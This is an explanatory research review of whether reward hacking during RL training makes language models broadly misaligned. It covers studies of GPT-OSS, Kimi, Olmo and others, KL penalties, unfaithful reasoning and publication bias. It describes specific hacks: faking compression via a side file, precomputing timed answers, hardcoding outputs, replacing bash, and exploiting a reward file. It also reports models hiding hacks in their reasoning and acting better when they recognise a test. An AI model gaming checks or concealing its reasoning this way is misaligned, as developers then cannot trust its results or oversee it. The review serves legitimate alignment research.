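A feature mediates the effect of hacking on a behaviour only if hacking changes the feature, the feature changes the behaviour, and hacking affects the behaviour less when researchers stop the feature from changing. Wang and colleagues have evidence for the first two conditions. But the toxic persona feature is an unlikely route from hacking to tool deception, because strengthening it did not make the model more deceptive on that test.

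The size of the change in the feature also matters. Suppose steering at strength 10 raises deception by 40 points, while hacking raises the same feature by only 0.5. If the effect is linear, hacking's change to the feature would raise deception by 2 points. If the feature has no effect until it passes a threshold above 0.5, deception would not rise at all. We can therefore infer little about the effect of hacking's small change from a large effect of strong steering.

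The missing experiment is to remove the feature from a model that hacks. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) instead removed the persona direction from a Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment fell from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. This is evidence that roughly half of that model's misalignment depended on the persona. However, the model learned from openly harmful advice, and a hacking model could work differently.

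To measure the share for hacking, researchers would have to remove the feature from the honest control model too, since removing a deception feature would probably make any model less deceptive. Let $Y$ be the deception rate of the intact model and $Y^{-}$ the rate without the feature. The share of the hacking effect that depends on the feature is then

$$1 - \frac{Y^{-}_{\text{hack}} - Y^{-}_{\text{control}}}{Y_{\text{hack}} - Y_{\text{control}}}$$

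For example, suppose the hacking model deceives in 30% of answers and the control in 10%, and that removing the feature lowers these rates to 18% and 7%. The effect of hacking falls from 20 points to 11, so 45% of the effect depends on the feature. Someone who looked only at the hacking model would see a 12-point fall and attribute 60% of the effect to the feature.

The same measurement could help settle the dispute about inoculation. If permission stops hacking from strengthening the persona, the feature should stay inactive in an inoculated hacking model even when researchers restore the training prompt. If the prompt only controls when the persona appears, restoring it should make the feature active again.

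## Why do some models hack without becoming misaligned?

A model that has permission to hack can learn to cheat and stay about as aligned as before. Yudelson and Ivanov got the same result without giving their models permission or telling them that hacks existed.

### Models that found the hacks themselves

GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 were trained by RL alone, with a curriculum (a chosen order and mix of tasks) to help them come across their first hacks. Both models found hacks fairly easily, whereas Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover hacks without documents or prompts.

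In most earlier studies, one to three hacks worked on every task, so a model could memorize them and ignore the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov adapted existing software benchmarks and wrote new tasks so that models would have to find a different weakness each time. For example, when a task asked for a compression program, one hack was to save the data uncompressed in a separate file, return a short string, and have the decompressor read the file. On timed tasks, a model could work out the answers before the timer started. GPT-OSS usually thought about how to solve the problem and then wrote something like "but we can cheat". Kimi mostly hardcoded the expected outputs and never said it was going to cheat.

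The hacking spread to tasks outside the training set. Both models tried to hack more often than their untrained versions and succeeded more often, including in a chess game against a strong engine. However, they tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. In one maze task, the model could have found the file that calculated its reward. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the file. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to get reward.

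Training barely changed misalignment. Scores on Anthropic's six scenarios were about zero both before and after, apart from Kimi's failures on Monitor Disruption, which predated training. The rate of misaligned answers to the standard emergent misalignment questions stayed around 1%. The trained and untrained GPT-OSS also did not differ significantly on Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model acts out scenarios with the model under test and another scores the transcripts.

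The researchers also tried to cause misalignment. If permission to hack protects a model, a prohibition might do the opposite, because a model that hacks anyway learns to disobey an instruction it associates with being good. Midway through training, they added a prompt that called hacking "one of the clearest signs of a broken, misaligned model". After about 50 steps, GPT-OSS hacked slightly more on one benchmark, and nothing else changed.

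This is a weak test of the idea. The model had already learned to hack before it saw the prohibition, so training had little left to reinforce. Its reasoning also never mentioned the prompt, and a model that no longer attends to an instruction may not learn much about defiance from breaking it. Prohibiting the hacks from the first step would be a better test. Golechha and colleagues came close by asking their models from the start not to use the hacks, with mixed results.

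### How much a score of zero can rule out

In these two runs, frequent and varied hacking wasn't enough to cause broad misalignment. Hacking could still be harmful in other models or environments, and Yudelson and Ivanov consider their result almost no evidence against the idea that hacking will make future models misaligned.

The study compared the trained models with the untrained ones and had no control trained with the hacks blocked. That matters less than usual, because there was almost no misalignment to explain. A control could still have mattered if honest training would have lowered the misalignment scores, but only Kimi's Monitor Disruption score was above zero and could have fallen.

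The number of runs is a bigger limitation. Yudelson and Ivanov seem to have had one main run for each model, and they acknowledge that they may have tried too few seeds. Suppose that hacking makes a model misaligned in a share $q$ of runs. The chance that $k$ independent runs all stay aligned is

$$(1-q)^k$$

If each run has a 90% chance of becoming misaligned, two runs both stay aligned only 1% of the time, so the result is good evidence against an effect that strong and consistent. If the chance is one third, two runs both stay aligned 44% of the time, and it would take eight runs to bring the chance that all of them stay aligned below 5%. This calculation also treats GPT-OSS and Kimi as interchangeable. If they aren't, there is only one run for each.

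Small effects are also easy to miss, since a model that misbehaves in 2% of answers has a 13% chance of giving 100 good answers in a row.

The choice of test matters too. Jose and Stastny also used Petri and did find more misalignment in their hacking models. But they kept only the eight of Petri's 38 scoring dimensions that were relevant to misalignment and distinguished between their models. Dropping dimensions on which the models scored similarly makes a difference easier to find. Yudelson and Ivanov have released their trained models, so someone could score them on the same eight dimensions.

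A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Golechha and colleagues added various sentences to the start of the prompt for an Olmo-32B model that had learned to hack. Telling the model that it was being evaluated lowered its misalignment score more than telling it to act ethically. In Monitor Disruption, some answers included explicit reasoning about being tested, and the judge rated all of them aligned. The samples were small, and the researchers are not confident in the effect.

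RL can make this kind of suspicion more common. During part of o3's capabilities training, which included no alignment tasks, OpenAI found that the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model still misbehaved at a high rate in many of those tests, so such remarks don't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI also found no misaligned persona and no misaligned answers on two of the evaluations that Anthropic had used. But successful hacking was very rare during this training, so the o3 run doesn't show what effect hacking has.

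### Are some models less susceptible?

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the choice of model is probably not the main explanation for a null result. The simplest explanation would be that GPT-OSS and Kimi don't become misaligned easily, but both did when Yudelson and Ivanov repeated the original emergent misalignment experiment, which uses SFT. They also note that the UK institute saw some misalignment in GPT-OSS after RL.

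The institute's evidence is weaker than it looks because most of it comes from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Nobody in these studies has made GPT-OSS-120B, the version Yudelson and Ivanov used, noticeably more misaligned by teaching it to hack through RL.

The SFT result doesn't settle the question either, because a model that easily becomes misaligned when trained on examples might be less likely to when trained with rewards. Safety training partly protected OpenAI's o3-mini from misalignment in RL, and it may have protected GPT-OSS too, which had been through OpenAI's full training before Yudelson and Ivanov received it.

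The table compares the starting models in three studies. A reasoning model is one trained to think at length before it answers.

| Starting model | Study | Reasoning model | How it learned of the hacks | Misalignment after it learned to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Jose and Stastny | No | Prompt or documents | Rose |
| Olmo-7B and Olmo-32B | Golechha and colleagues | No | Prompt or documents | Rose, mostly in one or two scenarios |
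| GPT-OSS-20B | Golechha and colleagues | Yes | Prompt | Rose, mostly in Monitor Disruption |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Golechha and colleagues | Yes | Prompt | Barely changed |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yudelson and Ivanov | Yes | Found them during RL | Near zero |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yudelson and Ivanov | Yes | Found them during RL | Unchanged |

All the models that stayed aligned were reasoning models, and a commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's study proposed that starting from a non-reasoning model makes emergent misalignment more likely. GPT-OSS-20B is an exception, as a reasoning model that did become misaligned. The models also differ in other ways, such as safety training and size, so reasoning may not be what kept them aligned.

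Another commenter suggested that Claude has a more consistent persona than other models, behaving like the same character in very different situations. Consistency should make a model harder to trick into bad behaviour, but it should also make bad behaviour learned in one situation spread further. Golechha and colleagues similarly suggest that because many open models struggle even to give their own name, learning to do bad things may not teach them that they are bad. Giving an open model character training before RL would test this, but they haven't done so.

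Model families differ in how far hacking itself spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from adding a particular comment to altering the test inputs. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B were about equally able to find the new exploits, each finding about 35% when the prompt asked for hacks. When it didn't, Qwen was less inclined to use them. It used fewer than 5%, while GPT-OSS used about 25%.

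EleutherAI didn't measure misalignment. But if models that spread hacking to new tasks more readily also became misaligned more readily, GPT-OSS should be one of the easier families to misalign, and the table suggests it is one of the harder ones. How far hacking spreads to new coding tasks may therefore be a poor guide to whether it spreads to blackmail or sabotage.

Part of the difference between model families may come from their earlier training data. In *Countdown-Code*, where models can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with its checker, hacking in 1% of SFT examples was enough for a model to learn it. The hacking then returned during RL and spread beyond the original task. Developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones, so two models that look equally honest at the start of RL could have been trained on very different amounts of cheating.

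### The variety and subject of the tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov also ask whether their hacks were too varied to cause misalignment. A model that uses the same trick thousands of times might come to treat hacking as part of its identity, while one that needs a different trick for each task might just learn the tricks. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and that it is hard to tell apart from insufficient training.

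Golechha and colleagues expect misalignment to be more likely when a model can learn many hacks than when it can learn only three. With three, they argue, the easiest thing to learn is the hacks themselves, which needn't affect the model's other behavior. With many, a general habit of looking for exploits becomes easier to learn, and that habit is more likely to be connected to the model's character.

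The existing results don't fit either prediction well. Jose and Stastny's model became misaligned with only a couple of simple hacks, which counts against the idea that memorized hacks are harmless. Anthropic's models became strongly misaligned in production environments that were probably at least as varied as Yudelson and Ivanov's, which counts against the idea that variety protects a model. Experimenters also can't fully control the number of hacks. GPT-OSS got around the deliberately varied tasks by replacing the bash program, which worked on all of them, although this did not become its main hack. Researchers could use EleutherAI's 26 exploits to test the effect of variety directly, by training the same model on the same problems with one, five or 20 kinds of exploit available.

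The narrow subject matter of the training is a less likely explanation, because every study in the table trained on coding, including those that found misalignment. Nearly all of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks were software engineering, and their models hacked more on such tasks than on others, so what the models learned could have been limited to coding. But training also increased hacking on some tasks unrelated to software.

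### The RL method and the KL penalty

RL itself does not prevent models from becoming misaligned. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that Jørgenvåg and colleagues made open models misaligned using GRPO with a language model as the grader. This had a stronger effect than SFT on the same number of samples, once a short warm-up had started the training.

Training settings and length could still matter. Yudelson and Ivanov had trouble finding good settings for Kimi. GPT-OSS began producing random text in a small share of its attempts near the end of its run. They discarded that part of the run, but the settings that caused the problem may have affected earlier checkpoints too. They also worry that they didn't train for long enough. Length alone seems an unlikely explanation, since the misalignment Jose and Stastny found appeared within 24 steps and stopped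 growing once every attempt was a hack.

The KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, has a clearer effect. In the UK institute's first study, it lowered misalignment and led models to reason as if they were solving the problem before submitting a hack. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful because it doesn't match what the model does.

In a June 2026 follow-up, the same UK AISI team trained Olmo-32B with and without the penalty, using three seeds, and its reasoning was less faithful with the penalty every time. Qwen-2.5-32B, trained with one seed, reasoned unfaithfully about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

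The mathematics of the penalty explains why this happens. Let $\pi(y_t)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to the token $y_t$, and $\pi_0(y_t)$ the probability that the starting model gives to it. With a reward $R$ and a penalty of size $\beta$, training maximizes the average of

$$R - \beta \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}$$

The model therefore receives a small penalty for every token that it is now more likely to write than the starting model was, including tokens in its reasoning. Suppose the trained model has a 50% chance of writing a sentence about exiting before the tests, and the starting model had a 0.02% chance. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty for the sentence is $0.02 \times \ln(2500) \approx 0.16$. Passing the tests earns a reward of 4, so the sentence is well worth writing if the model needs it to find the hack. If the model can write the hack without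 the sentence, leaving it out raises the total reward by 0.16.

Models can carry out simple hacks without reasoning. One reader of the first study deleted all reasoning from one of the published models, and it still hacked in 20 of 20 attempts. Applying the KL penalty only to the code and not to the reasoning roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Deducting 0.5 points for unfaithful reasoning removed it almost completely, even with the KL penalty in place.

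The models that reasoned openly about their hacks, one trained without a KL penalty and one trained with the penalty but docked points for unfaithful reasoning, had a misalignment rate about three times as high as the others. The second model's result suggests that the KL penalty doesn't reduce misalignment only by limiting how far the model can drift. What the model writes before a hack also seems to matter, as one would expect if RL reinforces the reasoning along with the hack.

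Part of the difference could come from how misalignment is measured. The institute warns that models with unfaithful reasoning may hide their misalignment better, because they don't reason openly about their goals and so give the judges less evidence. Scoring only what the models do, such as the emails they send, would help show how much of the difference is real.

Yudelson and Ivanov didn't use a KL penalty, so it can't explain their null result. Based on the institute's findings, leaving it out should have made misalignment more likely. GPT-OSS also stayed aligned even though it wrote openly that it was going to cheat, so open reasoning about hacks isn't enough to cause misalignment either. Kimi fits the institute's pattern better, since it hacked without saying so.

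### Does the model need to know that it is hacking?

The last explanation is that these models weren't trained on documents about reward hacking. Such documents could teach a model to group many different tricks under one concept, "reward hacking", which it may already associate with malicious AI. Learning to hack could then activate other bad behaviour. A model that has never seen the documents might learn the same tricks simply as ways to pass tests. Yudelson and Ivanov point out that this would explain why they found less misalignment than Anthropic and the UK institute, which both used such documents.

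The main evidence against this explanation is that Anthropic, the institute, and Jose and Stastny all found misalignment without documents when a prompt described the hacks. But the prompt may have the same effect as the documents by naming the behaviour as a hack. Misalignment would then depend on whether the model has a label for what it is doing. GPT-OSS used the word "cheat" without any help, which counts against this idea unless the label has to come from outside or carry worse associations.

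A direct test would use the same model and tasks in three sets of runs. One set would get documents about hacking, another a prompt that describes the hacks, and the third neither. Because documents and prompts also speed up hacking, researchers would have to compare the models at the same hack rate. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks would suit this experiment well, since their models learn to hack on them without help.

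### Failures that nobody published

One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's study wrote that, as far as they knew, people had privately tried several times to cause emergent misalignment by teaching models to hack through RL, in some cases before Anthropic's study, and hadn't published because the attempts failed. A second commenter said, with less confidence, that unpublished results of their own and others' also suggested weak effects in reasoning models. Neither commenter gave numbers.

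Suppose 20 teams run the experiment, and misalignment rises by 12 points in the models that become misaligned and does not rise in the others.

| Outcome | Attempts | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Model never learned to hack | 8 | 0 |
| Model hacked and stayed aligned | 9 | 1 |
| Model hacked and became misaligned | 3 | 3 |

The published studies make the effect look three times as large as it is. They include four models that hacked, three of which became misaligned, with an average increase of 9 points. Among all 12 models that hacked, only three became misaligned, and the average increase was 3 points.

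The eight models that never learned to hack don't belong in either average, because they can't show what hacking does. Some real experiments have also failed to produce hacking. When EleutherAI first tried to teach Qwen 3 models to hack by RL, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked for it, whatever the researchers changed. So the commenter's unpublished failures count against the effect only if those models did hack.

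Selective publication can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose hacking has no effect, but chance typically moves the difference between one hacking run and one control run by 3 points in either direction. If 20 teams each train one such pair and publish only differences above 5 points, about one team will publish, and it will report an effect of around 6 points. If each team instead averaged four runs of each kind, chance would produce a difference above 5 points for only about one team in 2,300.

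Publication bias is therefore a smaller worry for Jose and Stastny's controlled comparison, which had several runs per condition, than for results from single runs. It would not make their finding wrong for Llama in their environment, but it could make such models and environments seem much more common than they are. To estimate how common they are, teams would need to report every attempt in which the model learned to hack, along with its hack rate and the number of runs.
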